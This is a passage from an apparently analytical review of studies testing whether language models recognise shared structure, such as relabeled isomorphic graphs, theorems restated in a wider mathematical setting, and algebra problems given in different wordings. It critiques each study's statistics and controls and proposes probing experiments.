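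Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between models or settings with and without reasoning. Two compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, using Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three compared o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B. They counted a problem as a gain if only the reasoning version solved it. They argue that if reasoning improves the handling of structure, gains should appear on both problems in a matched pair, whereas better recall of facts may help with only one. In 63 of the 69 cases where a matched pair had any gain, only one of its problems did. They conclude that 91.3 per cent of the gains depended on knowledge.

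The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because chance alone would give a similar figure. There were 75 gains in all. If the gains in each comparison had fallen at random on the 288 problems, about 97 per cent of the pairs with a gain would have gained on only one problem, and about two pairs would have gained on both. Six pairs gained on both. If anything, this small excess is weak evidence that some gains came from shared structure.

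The measure also counts a gain as knowledge even when the model had already solved the partner problem without reasoning and solves both with reasoning. In two of the comparisons, there was almost no overall improvement to explain. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had missed but missed 20 that it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9.

Putting the necessary formula in the prompt would separate knowledge from structure more directly. If a model then succeeds, it had lacked the formula or failed to recall it, and if it still fails, it has trouble using it. Researchers did something similar when they gave GPT-4 a translation table for renamed Blocksworld.

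### A graph and its relabeled copy

Researchers can also test whether a model recognizes that two structures are the same. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B whether pairs of graphs were isomorphic. The graphs had different structures in 400 pairs, and in another 400 the second graph was a copy of the first with its node numbers shuffled. For example, the links 0-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 0-3 form a ring of four nodes. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 gives 0-2, 1-2, 1-3 and 0-3, which is still a ring.

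The prompts described the graphs in three formats and included either a bare question or detailed instructions. The instructions explained isomorphism and warned that node numbers are arbitrary. Depending on the model, prompt and format, accuracy was 91.5 to 100 per cent on pairs of different graphs but only 0 to 39.2 per cent on relabeled copies. Gemini almost always answered that the graphs were not isomorphic, so its high accuracy on the different pairs does not show that it compared the graphs.

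Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacked an important control. They never paired a graph with an exact copy of itself, node numbers included. If a model also answers "non-isomorphic" for exact copies, it is biased toward that answer, and the relabeling isn't the cause of its errors.

Their published figures do allow a partial check. In 100 of the different pairs, the graphs had the same number of nodes and the same numbers of links per node, so simple counting couldn't tell them apart. The table shows how often each model called a pair isomorphic when it had the detailed instructions, averaged over the three formats:

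| Model | Relabeled copies | Different graphs with matching counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 1% |

GPT-4o-mini accepted true copies only slightly more often than different graphs with matching counts. Llama accepted true copies far more often than those different graphs, so it apparently detected some of the shared structure despite its strong tendency to answer no. The comparison is rough because the copies had 5 to 20 nodes and the different graphs had 8 to 15.

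The detailed instructions also told the models to return only a label. The nodes of two 20-node graphs can be paired in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and finding the right pairing usually takes some searching. The study therefore shows that these models, all from 2024 and 2025, rarely recognize a relabeled graph when they answer at once, but not how they or newer models would do if they could work through the problem first.

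### Carrying a theorem to a wider setting

In *Objects Without Morphisms: What LLMs for Mathematics Do Not Represent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to restate mathematical results in the language of a neighboring field. Although the subtitle refers to what models represent, the study examined only their written output.

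For example, the members of a vector space can be added and multiplied by numbers from a field, which is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. A module is similar, but its numbers may come from a system without division, such as the whole numbers. Vector spaces are therefore a special case of modules. A writer who restates a result about vector spaces as one about modules must usually add that the numbers form a field, because "module" doesn't imply this as "vector space" does.

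Claude Opus 5 turned "Every vector space admits a basis" into "Every module admits a basis", which is false. A basis is a set of members from which every member can be built in exactly one way. The numbers 0 and 1 under addition modulo 2, with whole numbers as multipliers, form a module with no basis, because one times 1 and three times 1 both give 1. When instructed to state every necessary condition, Claude Opus 5 restored the requirement that the multipliers form a field and mentioned the axiom of choice, which the result also depends on, so it had the knowledge but hadn't used it.

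Wang and colleagues held back 45 statements for a final test. When models rewrote these toward the more general field, 60.6 per cent of the rewrites covered more objects than the original and none covered fewer. When they rewrote toward the more specific field, 28.3 per cent covered fewer objects and 0.3 per cent covered more. Every model showed this pattern. Claude Opus 5 widened the fewest statements (46.7 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 5 the most (73.3 per cent). When three of the models rewrote 25 statements by mathematicians, they widened 93.3 per cent.

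Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can translate terms between the two fields but are not constrained to carry over the conditions that go with them. Moving to a general setting is closer to a homomorphism than an isomorphism because it drops a detail that the result may need, much as the one-disk Tower of Hanoi drops the small disk.

Some of their own results suggest that the models do more than swap words. On an earlier set of 45 statements, Claude Opus 5 kept the original scope in 6 of the 12 cases where widening it would make the statement false, but in none of the 21 where the wider statement would still be true. Whether the wider statement was true therefore seems to have had some influence on what the model wrote. Widening a statement that stays true is also a good generalization, and the basic prompt asked for a rewrite in the language of the other field without saying that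 the scope had to stay the same. Mathematicians given the same prompt might widen some of the statements too.

When asked for every necessary condition, Claude Opus 5 stated the missing condition in 33 of 37 rewrites toward the general field, up from 8 of 37. But it also stated the condition in 25 rewrites in the other direction, up from 19, even though the condition is redundant there. The instruction made the model more explicit in general, and only partly better at judging when the condition matters.

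### What answers can say about internal state

A model that solves two matched versions may have learned each separately. After training on both graphs and text, the small Qwen model could have a separate procedure for each, as the Othello networks without shared tokens had a separate board for each vocabulary. Its final scores can't rule this out. Comparing training schedules is more informative, because the model learned more from the same number of text steps after training on graphs. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to make this comparison.

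Failure is just as ambiguous, because it may come from the wording. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the whole trip takes six hours. The solver must say how far he went. The matching equation is

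x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6,

which makes x about 15.7 miles. But x is the distance one way, and a reader could fairly take the question to be about the whole trip, which is 31.3 miles. A model that gave the second answer would have understood the structure perfectly and still disagreed with the equation's answer.

The required form of the answer can also cause failures. Nath and colleagues first allowed only a final answer in a strict format and counted any explanation as an error. When they asked for Python programs instead, some models that had done badly could solve the problems. Other attempts now failed because the program broke the formatting rules or crashed. Results often still depended on how the problem was worded.

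A model's errors can help explain why it failed. If it adds up every step of the fishing trip, that suggests it never encoded the problem as a graph. If it follows only one chain of the lawn problem, that suggests it found the graph but searched it badly. But each of these errors comes from a single written answer, and the text a model writes may not reflect how it reached its result.

The small models in the scheduling study are open, so researchers could check these explanations with a probe. They could train the probe on the graph problems to read the earliest time each step can finish, then apply it unchanged to the text problems. This is the fourth of the five tests described earlier. If the probe works on text when the model has been trained only on graphs, the model already encodes the text in the same form and goes wrong later in its computation. If the probe works only after the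 text stage, that stage probably taught the model to connect the words to the graph.
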